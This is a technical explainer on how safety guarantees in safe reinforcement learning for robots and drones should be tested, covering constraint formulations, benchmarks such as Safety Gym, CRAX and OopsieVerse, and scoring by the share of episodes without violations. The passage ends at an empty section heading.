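# How to Test Safe Reinforcement Learning for Physical Systems

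## What a safety guarantee claims and what a test of it must do

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Safe RL adds safety constraints that the controller must respect. Its intended uses include robots, driverless cars and medical treatment. Many safe RL algorithms come with a safety guarantee, which is a claim that a constraint will hold, always or with a stated probability, if certain assumptions are true. Whether an experiment is relevant to such a claim depends on the claim's exact wording, which varies a good deal from paper to paper.

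For example, in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a small drone, the Crazyflie quadcopter. The drone has to fly to a hover target that changes every five seconds, in an arena where some obstacles move at random and others move towards it. The controller issues a velocity command 100 times a second. Each attempt, or episode, lasts ten seconds, so it contains 1,000 decisions. The team trained the controller in a simulator and then tested it on a real drone.

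The state is the situation at a given moment, such as the positions and speeds of the drone and the obstacles. The policy is the learned rule, here a neural network, that maps what the drone observes to a command. In a task like this, the reward rises as the drone nears its target. The cost is a separate signal that is above zero whenever the drone violates a safety constraint, for example by entering the margin around an obstacle.

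One could drop the second signal and instead subtract points from the reward for each violation, but it is hard to choose how many. On a squatting task for a humanoid robot, Mestres and colleagues found that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm with no mechanism for constraints, did about as well as their own method with the right penalty. However, the right penalty differed from task to task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. On the drone, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

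The standard model of safe RL therefore keeps reward and cost apart. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) the learner has to find a policy that will

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost and d is the cost limit. E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, since chance affects the starting position, the physics and the policy's own choices. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and when it is less than 1, later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision in the last of the drone's 1,000 steps weighs about 0.00004 times as much as one in the first. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for safe RL, uses the undiscounted sum for scoring and counts a policy as safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes,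 stays below 25.

### Forms of constraint

The CMDP's limit on expected total cost is one way to write a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven. The table gives undiscounted versions of the four that matter most for testing. The last row is the survey's almost-sure condition on each step, with the threshold set at zero.

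| Form | Condition | Violations it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d | Any number in one episode, if other episodes bring the average down |
| Probability of violation | P(any unsafe state in the episode) ≤ δ | Any number, in at most a share δ of episodes |
| Bound at every step | E[ cₜ ] ≤ dₜ for every t | Occasional ones at any step, if the average for that step stays low |
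| No violation almost surely | P(cₜ = 0) = 1 for every t | None, except with probability zero |

Suppose the drone incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside an obstacle's margin, and the cost limit is 25. Policy A spends 20 steps inside a margin in every episode, spread evenly over the ten seconds. Policy B stays outside every margin in 95 episodes out of 100, but in each of the other five it enters one and stays there for 400 steps. Policy C never enters a margin.

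| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Episodes with a violation | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Expected total cost ≤ 25 | met | met | met |
| Expected cost at every step ≤ 0.05 | met | met | met |
| Probability of violation ≤ 10% | not met | met | met |
| No violation almost surely | not met | not met | met |

All three policies satisfy the CMDP, although A violates the constraint on every flight. The choice of cost can make this worse. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, a drone that crashes in every episode has an average cost of 1, well below a limit of 25.

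*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains an average and states that this does not guarantee that each individual trajectory stays within the limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check on each action at run time, because a policy can satisfy its constraint on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank safety in three levels: hard constraints, which the system must never violate; constraints that hold with a stated probability; and constraints that the method only encourages. They place the CMDP's constraint on expected total cost in the lowest level. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most safe RL research treats safety as a soft constraint.

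A tight enough limit on expected cost also limits the probability of violation, because the chance of at least one violation in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of steps in violation. A cost limit of 0.05 therefore holds that chance to 5%, while a limit of 25 implies nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. A low probability of violation does not imply a low expected cost, since Policy B violates in 5% of episodes and has an expected cost of 20. Mestres and colleagues constrained the total cost because training on the probability itself tended to stall. With γ = 1, their version of the total-cost constraint implies the probabilistic one exactly. With γ below 1, it leaves some slack. Over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, their formula gives a slack far greater than 1, so the constraint no longer implies any limit on the probability unless the designer tightens the cost limit to compensate.

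*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out that when constraints apply to each step, a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. But even if each step is very likely to be safe, a whole episode may not be. If each of the drone's 1,000 steps is safe with probability 99.9%, independently of the rest, only about 37% of episodes pass without a violation.

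An "almost surely" guarantee can still permit violations. One form that Wachi and colleagues list requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode with probability 1. That rules out policy B, whose bad episodes cost 400, but it lets policy A keep clipping margins indefinitely. They show that this form amounts to a check at each step against the remaining budget, so a drone with a limit of 25 may violate for 25 steps and then no more. Only a limit of zero makes the budget a hard constraint. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a zero limit because, when costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means no violation, whereas any positive limit introduces an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. However, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) caution in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit of zero may produce a policy that earns very little reward.

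Whether a constraint should be hard or soft depends on the consequences of violating it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid, and accepts soft constraints for recoverable violations, such as a slight overshoot in speed.

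### The period and the assumptions

Besides its constraint, a guarantee has to name the period it covers and the assumptions on which it rests.

A safety guarantee may cover training, deployment or both. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car, which should not crash while it explores during training and should respect its constraints once in service. Few algorithms are guaranteed safe in both periods under the CMDP's form of constraint. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, the usual baselines, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, have no safety guarantee in either period. Offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data, count as safe during training because they control nothing while they train, but several have no guarantee for deployment.

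The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, that every policy executed during training keeps its expected cost within the limit. With δ = 0.05, this would hold in at least 90% of training runs. Even in those runs, individual episodes may exceed the limit, because the guarantee covers only expected cost. The 90% is therefore not a safety probability, which is the share of episodes completed without any violation.

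Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. Four kinds of assumption are common. The designer may need at least a rough model of the dynamics. The guarantee may also require a known bound on disturbances, such as the strongest gust the drone will meet. The proof may assume that the controller knows the system's state accurately; Brunke and colleagues assume access to state measurements, possibly noisy, and leave aside the problem of estimating the state. Finally, the system must start somewhere from which it can stay safe, since no policy can save a drone released at full speed toward a wall a centimetre away.

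The drone controller has a safety guarantee, but the experiments on it did not meet all of the guarantee's assumptions. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, each policy in the first K updates satisfies the constraint up to a small margin, if the initial policy does. The guaranteed probability falls with every update. With δ̄ = 0.0001, it is 90% after 1,000 updates. The margin shrinks as the learner gathers more episodes per update and as the bias in its estimates falls. The proof assumes, among other things, a minimum number of episodes per update and a maximum step size. Mestres and colleagues report that their experiments met neither condition and that they have no tight figures for the bias. The trained policy kept its violation rate low in simulation and avoided the obstacles in real flight, but the proof does not guarantee these results.

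### Why return-only benchmarks cannot test a guarantee

Many of the best-known RL benchmarks have no cost signal. In a comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, OpenAI Gym, the Atari games, the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World all lack a safety component, unlike purpose-built suites such as Safety Gym. Benchmarks without a cost signal rank algorithms by return, the total reward per episode, which can put the more dangerous policy first. In one episode of a navigation task that Tomilin and colleagues plot, PPO had the higher return, reaching 33 goals by cutting straight through hazards. CRPO, an algorithm that switches to reducing cost whenever its estimated cost exceeds the limit, reached 31 goals and went around most of the hazards.

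Benchmarks can also hide damage by resetting the system automatically. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that ordinary benchmarks assume a mechanism that returns the system to its starting point as often as the learner needs, which the real world does not supply. After a crash, the learner loses only the reward it would have collected in the rest of the episode. On a real robot, someone has to fetch the machine and perhaps repair it. *Leave no Trace* (2017), whose method learns to reset itself and abort early, also contrasts easy resets in simulation with laborious ones on hardware. It acknowledges that a learner cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. A benchmark that scores only the finished policy omits those visits, which are the evidence needed to test a guarantee that covers training.

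### Five requirements for a test

The following requirements are one interpretation of what an experiment must do, given the constraint, the period and the assumptions. They do not come from any standard or survey.

1. Violating the constraint must pay. If the most rewarding route is also the safe one, any competent learner passes. Tomilin and colleagues ran plain PPO, which ignores costs, on their eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It stayed under the cost limit on two tasks at the easiest level, on one at the middle level and on none at the hardest. Where PPO passes, a pass by a safe RL algorithm is no evidence that its safety mechanism works. An unconstrained learner therefore belongs in every test as a control.

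2. A policy that is both safe and useful must exist, and the score must reward finding it. A drone that never takes off never collides. In the same experiments PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on cost automatically during training, kept within the limit on every task at the two harder levels and had the highest reward among the safe methods on none of them. The opposite fault is a task nobody could pass, with obstacles that close in faster than the drone can fly. Theorists assume this away: *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* requires that a safe policy exist from the starting state and calls the condition mild. The designer of a benchmark can check it, with a hand-written controller or a human pilot.

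3. The test must record violations one by one. Mestres and colleagues plot the share of episodes with at least one violation, which separates policy A from policy B at a glance. Benchmark conventions often pull the other way. The method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) learns from information about the safety of individual states, yet its authors scored it on average cost per episode so as to compare it with earlier work, and they say plainly that the results do not show whether the constraint held state by state. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between its own per-step constraint and the cumulative budgets of Safety-Gymnasium. Severity needs a record too, since a long graze and a brief, deep intrusion can add up to the same cost.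 *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies that act on images and spoken or written instructions, reports the depth of the worst violation instead of a sum.

4. The tester must be able to break each assumption by a measured amount. As long as the assumptions hold, one violation of a hard constraint refutes the guarantee, or shows that the software does not implement the proof. Once an assumption fails, a violation refutes nothing and only shows how much margin the system had. A tester who cannot tell which case applies cannot interpret the result. Xu and colleagues list the places where reality departs from the model: sensors misreport the state, actuators fail to carry out the command, and the physics differs from the simulator's. Each of these can become a dial. For the drone, Mestres and colleagues varied thrust, drag and command delay at random during training to prepare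 the policy for real flight. A test would push the same quantities past the training range in steps, and note where violations begin.

5. The number of trials must suit the failure rate claimed. A run of 128 clean episodes is weak evidence for a rate of one in 10,000, and no finite run confirms "never". What counts as a trial also depends on the guarantee. If its probability refers to the randomness of learning, the trials are whole training runs, each from its own random starting point, or seed. Mestres and colleagues used five seeds, and a method that produced a safe policy in only 80% of its runs would still show five safe ones about a third of the time.

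## Simulated benchmarks that allow a budget of violations

Most published comparisons of safe RL algorithms come from simulated tasks with a cost limit, often 25 per episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) used this limit when it introduced Safety Gym, a suite of such tasks. Later suites added new robots, new physics software and much faster simulation, but the most widely used of them kept the limit of 25.

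### One Safety Gym task, step by step

Safety Gym combines three simulated robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) with three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box). Each combination comes in three levels. Level 0 has no constraint and is for debugging ordinary RL. Level 1 adds unsafe elements and level 2 adds more of them, so there are 18 constrained environments. The level 1 goal task for Point is one of the simplest.

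The Point robot moves on a flat floor. One actuator turns it and another drives it forwards or backwards, so an action is two numbers between −1 and +1. Its sensors can include an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a velocity sensor and a simplified lidar. The lidar has a separate ring of readings around the robot for each kind of object, so goals and hazards appear on different rings.

The simulator scatters the objects afresh at the start of each episode so that the policy cannot memorise a route. The hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. At each step the policy reads the sensors and issues an action, the physics engine MuJoCo computes the movement, and the environment returns a reward and a cost. The reward is a bonus for moving towards the goal and a further bonus for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The cost is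 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise.

With a limit of 25, the robot may spend an average of 2.5% of its time in hazards. Entering a hazard is recorded in the cost signal but does not slow the robot, damage it or end the episode. Ray and colleagues treat the limit as a choice for the system's designer and leave it out of the task definition. They used 25 for all 18 environments and did not derive it from any physical tolerance.

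They also recommend measuring the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. A run that kept to the limit on average would have a rate of 0.025.

### From gridworlds to Safety-Gymnasium

The first of these benchmarks was AI Safety Gridworlds, which DeepMind published in 2017. Its tasks use small two-dimensional grids. The agent receives a reward, while a hidden performance function measures whether it reached the objective safely. According to Ray and colleagues, only one of the gridworlds was meant to measure safe exploration. Safety Gym replaced the grids with simulated robots and gave the learner the safety signal as a cost.

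Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) offered safe navigation tasks on Bullet, an open-source physics engine. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) describes another suite, GUARD, as standardising constrained problems across classic control domains.

Safety Gym depended on a software package that lost support after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym's tasks on current software and added two robots, speed limits for walking robots, camera input, tasks for several agents, and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. They also published a library of 16 algorithms and ran it on 54 environments. Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe RL in continuous control.

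Ji and colleagues' results show that whether an algorithm stays within the cost limit can depend on its implementation. On the level 1 goal task for the Point robot, their own implementation of PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 1.50 times the limit, while an older implementation from OpenAI had 0.77 times the limit. Averaging over tasks can also hide a failure. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe RL algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on the speed-limit tasks. For TRPO-Lagrangian, this is true only of the mean over the six single-robot tasks, which is 0.98 times the limit. Its cost on the humanoid robot was 2.38 times the limit.

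### How Lagrangian methods weigh reward against cost

Instead of fixing the penalty for cost in advance, Lagrangian methods adjust it during training. They look for the policy parameters θ that maximise

L(θ, λ) = J_r(θ) − λ ( J_c(θ) − d )

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and d the cost limit. The multiplier λ, which is never negative, acts as a price on cost. After each batch of experience the algorithm updates it:

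λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( J_c − d ) )

Here η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. In CRAX, for example, PPO-Lagrangian starts with λ = 0 and η = 3 and uses the cost per step, so a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 0.025. A policy with a total cost of 100 over those steps would raise λ by 3 × (0.100 − 0.025) = 0.225.

The penalty weight λ starts at zero, so the policy at first learns without regard to violations. The weight then responds with a delay, and the level of violations tends to swing around the limit. Ji and colleagues saw wider swings with PPO-Lagrangian than with CPO, which solves a constrained problem at each update. Another variant uses a PID controller, a method from control engineering, to set λ from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. In Ji and colleagues' experiments,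 this variant spent less time far above the limit.

If the cost falls to 15, the update lowers the Lagrange multiplier, and the policy drifts back towards the limit of 25 wherever violations earn reward. A Lagrangian method that works perfectly therefore tends to produce a policy that uses up its violation budget in an average episode. With a limit of zero, the multiplier could never fall, and the policy might end up hardly moving.

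Ray and colleagues tested both kinds of algorithm on Safety Gym with three seeds per environment. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess over the limit to about 3% of plain PPO's and kept 24% of its return. CPO kept 78% of plain PPO's return but also 59% of its excess. This was surprising because CPO is designed to keep each update close to the constraint. Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors.

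### CRAX

In June 2026, Tomilin and colleagues published a large comparison using CRAX, which runs both the physics and the learning on a graphics processor. Its peak speed was 25 to 180 times higher than Safety-Gymnasium's on three tasks that both include. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

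The benchmark has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty:

| Task and robot | Source of reward | Source of cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (Point) | Reaching goals | Hazards | 12 hazards to 20 |
| Circle (Point) | Circling at a set radius | Leaving the arena, hazards | Smaller arena, 2 hazards added |
| Push (Point) | Pushing a block to a goal | Hazards | The goal starts to move |
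| Velocity (humanoid) | Moving forward | Exceeding a speed limit | 1.41 to 0.71 m/s |
| Height (humanoid) | Moving forward | Rising above a height limit | 1.30 to 1.00 m |
| Pathway (two-legged walker) | Moving forward | Stepping in hazards, falling | Gaps between hazards shrink from 6 to 2 m at most |
| Lift (six-legged spider) | Moving forward | Restricted feet touching the floor | 2 restricted feet to 4 |
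| Reach (two-link arm) | Approaching a target | Arm overlapping hazards | 4 hazards to 10 |

Each algorithm trained for 500 million steps per run, with ten seeds. The main text describes the scores as averages over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but an appendix describes them as sums from training episodes. An algorithm won a task if it had the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25. The last column of the next table applies a limit of 27 to the same costs.

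| Algorithm | Treatment of cost | Wins (of 24) | Safe, limit 25 | Safe, limit 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward at a fixed weight | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts λ | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts λ with a PID controller | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the policy its remaining budget | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost exceeds the limit | 8 | 71% | 88% |
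| FOCOPS | Bounds cost while restricting the size of each update | 6 | 83% | 96% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% | 88% |

P3O won most often, and PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit most often. But much of the difference in safety comes from tiny margins. PPO-Lagrangian failed once, with a cost of 25.3, and P3O failed seven times, with costs from 25.2 to 29.0. Plain PPO received the same "not safe" label for a cost of 1,244.7 on the second level of the velocity task. On the first level of the goal task, FOCOPS earned more than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 against 34.3) but lost because its cost was 25.1 rather than 24.9. That difference is too small for an engineer to call one policy safe and the other dangerous.

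The same limit also permits different amounts of violation in different tasks. Episodes last 200 steps in Reach and 2,000 in Push, Pathway and Velocity. If each step in violation had a cost of 1, the limit would permit violations for 12.5% of an episode in Reach and 1.25% in the longer tasks. But the cost per step also varies. Breaking the speed limit has a fixed cost, while stepping near the edge of a hazard in Pathway has a lower cost than stepping in its centre.

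The ranking by reward also depends on hyperparameter settings. One PPO setting limits how far a single update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 in a side experiment with three seeds, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the first level of Push rose from 25 to 81, with its cost still just under the limit. FOCOPS had ranked first on that level in the main comparison with 64. Costs were much less sensitive to such settings, at least for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS.

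#### Seeds

To find out how many runs a comparison needs, the team trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the eight level 1 tasks and measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean score. It averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. A few seeds can also give false confidence. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

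These percentages average over reward and cost, so the interval for cost alone may be narrower. Still, 5% of a cost of 25 is 1.25, which is more than the margin that decides several verdicts in the table. Averaging over seeds also hides differences between runs. A mean cost of 24.9 could come from ten similar policies, or from five with a cost of 10 and five with a cost of 39.8.

#### Violations during training

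For four of the algorithms, the team also measured the average excess over the limit during training. P3O learned quickly but had the largest excess on seven of the eight level 1 tasks. On the velocity task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. Three of the four algorithms exceeded the limit while learning that task, but all four were within it at the end. Unlike the cost rate that Ray and colleagues recommend, this measure doesn't count cost below the limit, so a score of zero means only that the algorithm never exceeded the limit.

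#### Camera images

In most of the experiments, the policy receives readings of the robot's movement and of nearby objects. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64 × 64 pixel images. No algorithm learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight level 1 tasks. Plain PPO, which has no cost constraint, failed too, so the constraint cannot be the only obstacle. On Goal, Circle and Push, every algorithm got less reward with a camera on the robot than with the usual readings, and still less with an external camera, which also made the cost limit especially hard to meet. A robot that relies on cameras may therefore do worse on both reward and cost than the main results suggest.

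### Cost as physical damage

In all these suites the cost is a stand-in for harm. The designer assigns a cost of 1 to entering a circle, for example, even though nothing breaks. OopsieVerse, which Balaji and colleagues published in June 2026, instead estimates the damage a robot does to household objects and to itself. It has 32 tasks, with 21 distinct designs, in two existing simulators. In most of them the robot can finish quickly and risk damage, or work more carefully and avoid it.

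Each object starts with a health of 100 and loses health through force, heat, cold or liquid. For mechanical damage, the software splits the contact forces on a part into the component along its acceleration, F∥, which is large in a collision, and the component across it, F⊥, which is large when something squeezes the part. The damage at each step is

damage = Λ · max( α F∥ + β F⊥ − E, 0 )

where α and β weight the two components, E is the load the part can bear and Λ sets how fast it deteriorates beyond that. Suppose an egg has α = β = 1, E = 5 and Λ = 2. A grip with a load of 4 never harms it. A load of 8 takes away 6 points per step and destroys the egg in 17 steps. Heat and liquid work in the same way, with a tolerated range and a rate of damage outside it.

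A gentle touch now adds no cost, a hard one adds more than a light one, and the amount depends on what the robot touches. Health does not recover, so the damage from an early mistake remains for the rest of the episode. Balaji and colleagues show that total damage can also serve as the cost in a CMDP, although a limit on average damage would still permit serious harm. For example, a budget of 20 points lets a policy crush the egg in one episode out of five.

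Their own experiments use a penalty instead of a budget. In one, a simulated arm had to learn from scratch to place a plate on a counter. With task reward alone, it learned to drop the plate, because that quickly reduced the distance to the target. It almost never finished without damage. With a damage penalty, it finished without damage in over 80% of attempts.

GR00T, a robot policy from NVIDIA that acts on images and instructions, opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes, but only 4% of episodes ended with the door open and nothing damaged. The corresponding figures were 88% and 8% for turning on a stove, and 60% and 0% for lighting wood. The reported number of episodes per task is 30, although the percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 episodes.

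It is unclear how well the estimated damage matches real damage. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas are approximations and that users must set parameters for each object by hand. They tested policies for two of the tasks on a real robot arm, with ten attempts per task. Policies trained on demonstrations with the damaging episodes removed behaved unsafely in 15% of attempts, compared with 75% for policies trained on demonstrations collected without damage feedback. This suggests that the damage signal helps distinguish safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. However, the team judged damage in the real-arm trials by eye, such as by seeing a spill on a laptop, so the trials did not test whether the estimated amounts of damage were accurate.

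### The case for a budget

A budget suits harm that accumulates in small amounts. A gearbox wears a little with each hard start, and a battery loses a little capacity with each fast charge. If an operator runs a large fleet and pays for the average wear, a limit on the average is the right constraint. The same goes for fuel, electricity or any other resource with a fixed allowance. Ray and colleagues add that a safety measure usually has a saturation point, below which further reductions don't make the system meaningfully safer. The cost limit marks that point, so the learner doesn't sacrifice reward for reductions that have no practical benefit.

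Budgets also let designers grade difficulty and see partial progress. None of the eight algorithms reached an average cost of zero in any of CRAX's 24 cases, so a test that failed every policy with a single violation could not have ranked them. They were trained for a limit of 25, though, and some might have done better with a stricter one. Designers can also change the limit to see how much performance is lost to safety. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, it adapted to each, but lost much more reward when the limit was tightened than it gained when the limit was loosened.

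Benchmarks that allow a budget of violations are also faster to use. Small violations are frequent enough to measure in every episode, so the average cost settles after relatively few episodes, whereas a rare collision may never appear. This makes the budget a sensible first filter for a researcher with dozens of variants to compare.

None of this helps much when even one violation is unacceptable. The lowest limit Tomilin and colleagues tried was 15. They contrast driving, where they consider perfect safety unattainable in some circumstances, with nuclear reactor control, where they see no margin for error.

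### How the benchmarks fare against the five requirements

**Violations must increase reward.** The benchmarks largely meet this requirement. In Safety-Gymnasium, plain PPO exceeded the limit on all 26 single-robot tasks for which Ji and colleagues list results, by factors of 1.3 to 38. In CRAX, plain PPO stayed within the limit in only three of 24 cases, and it had the best result in two of those.

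**A safe and useful policy must exist, and the score must reward it.** These benchmarks only partly meet this requirement. Safety Gym's recommended ranking puts every policy that satisfies the constraint above every policy that does not, and then compares return and cost rate. That is reasonable if a useful safe policy exists, but for some tasks there is little evidence of one. On Safety Gym's Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the limit with an average return of zero. On the third level of CRAX's Lift task, the five algorithms that stayed within the limit each earned a reward of 0.1 or less, and P3O's 0.1 counts as one of its eight wins. A hand-written controller that walked on the two permitted feet would show that this task is possible.

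**The test must record each violation.** The simulators already produce a cost at every step, and Safety Gym supplies a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, but the headline scores average these costs over episodes and seeds. OopsieVerse comes closer because it reports the share of episodes completed safely. Its definition of a safe episode varies between experiments. In those on learning from demonstrations, every object's health must stay above 95, while in the GR00T tests the episode must have no damage events.

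**The tester must be able to break each assumption by a measured amount.** Random layouts test whether a policy copes with new arrangements, but these come from the same distribution as in training. Ray and colleagues propose moving a policy from level 1 to level 2 as a test of transfer, but leave the experiment to others. CRAX's main comparison trains and scores each policy at the same level, with the same physics and sensors. The suite safe-control-gym is an exception because it can inject disturbances into a robot's inputs and state.

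**The number of trials must suit the claim.** Ten seeds can reasonably support the claim that an algorithm's average cost is well below 25, but not that it is 24.9 rather than 25.1. They provide poor support for claims about rare violations, which need confidence bounds on a failure rate. Even OopsieVerse's 30 episodes per task can miss rare damage. A policy that causes damage in one of every 30 episodes on average has a 36% chance of finishing all 30 without any.

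## Tests in which one violation counts as failure

A limit of 25 makes sense for wear or fuel, but where any violation is catastrophic, it allows violations that the constraint is meant to prevent, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong argue in *SB-TRPO*.

They also object to how the cost limit is chosen. According to Wagner and colleagues, the average cost an algorithm must be allowed to make progress is around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, around 10 on a pushing task and well below 1 on the speed-limit tasks. It also varies with the algorithm and the neural network. A designer who raises the limit until training works is basing the safety requirement on how hard the task is to learn, when it should depend on the harm.

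### Scoring by clean episodes

Wagner and colleagues add two measures to the usual averages of reward and cost. For N episodes, where episode i has return Rᵢ and total cost Cᵢ:

safety probability = (1/N) Σ 1[Cᵢ = 0]

safe reward = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · 1[Cᵢ = 0]

The term 1[Cᵢ = 0] is 1 for an episode without violations and 0 otherwise, so a single violating step makes the whole episode's return count as zero. If a policy earns 10 in each of four episodes and touches a hazard once in one of them, its safety probability is 75% and its safe reward is 7.5.

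The team used these measures to compare its own algorithm, SB-TRPO, with ten existing ones on five level 2 navigation tasks and two speed-limit tasks. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with five seeds, and the ten baselines had a cost limit of zero. These are the results for the Goal task with the Point robot, in order of safety probability:

| Algorithm | Average cost | Safety probability | Return | Safe reward |
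|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 8.7 | 88% | −2.5 | −2.2 |
| CPO | 9.3 | 86% | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| RCPO | 12 | 85% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PCPO | 18 | 81% | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| PPO-PID | 17 | 81% | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 17 | 79% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| SB-TRPO | 18 | 68% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| P3O | 36 | 64% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 42 | 47% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 88 | 34% | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| CUP | 110 | 15% | 7.2 | 0.95 |

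Seven of the eleven would meet an average cost limit of 25, but none of them completed more than 88% of episodes without a violation. SB-TRPO's average cost was 18, but 68% of its episodes had no cost, so the other 32% averaged about 56, more than twice the limit.

The results were better on easier tasks. On Circle with the Car robot, SB-TRPO and CPO both completed 99% of episodes without a violation, and on the speed-limit task for the one-legged Hopper, both had rates that rounded to 100%. On the Goal and Push tasks, no algorithm with a positive safe reward completed more than 79% of episodes without a violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment, even to their own method.

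These comparisons call for some caution because the team was testing a rival to the baselines. It tried several values of SB-TRPO's one new setting but left the baselines at their library's default settings, apart from the cost limit. It also took the scores from the last 50 episodes of training, when the policies still chose actions partly at random, so the safety probabilities might be different without that randomness. The study considers only the finished policy and assumes that violations during training happen in simulation or under controlled conditions.

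### Raising the limit to 15

The team then retrained four of the baselines with a limit of 15. Each cell below gives the safety probability, followed by the safe reward.

| Algorithm | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 99%, 0.96 | 54%, 8.3 | 86%, −1.3 | 69%, 0.29 |
| C-TRPO | 97%, 0.54 | 69%, 11 | 88%, −2.2 | 66%, 1.2 |
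| RCPO | 90%, 10 | 61%, 9.4 | 85%, −0.01 | 71%, 1.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81%, 11 | 44%, 6.8 | 79%, 0.09 | 82%, −0.18 |

On the speed-limit task for the Swimmer robot, the four algorithms had safety probabilities between 33% and 99% with a limit of zero. With a limit of 15, all four probabilities were below 1%, and the algorithms' safe reward was close to zero.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that a higher limit can greatly reduce safety without a matching gain in reward. This happened on Swimmer, but on Car Circle a higher limit gave CPO and C-TRPO much more safe reward. C-TRPO's safe reward there was 11, higher than SB-TRPO's 7.5, although SB-TRPO had far fewer episodes with violations. On Point Goal, RCPO with a limit of 15 had about the same safety probability as SB-TRPO and somewhat less safe reward.

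Positive limits are therefore much more objectionable as a pass mark than as a training setting. A researcher can train with a limit of 15, if that helps the algorithm learn, and still judge the finished policy by the share of episodes without violations.

### Why algorithms struggle with a limit of zero

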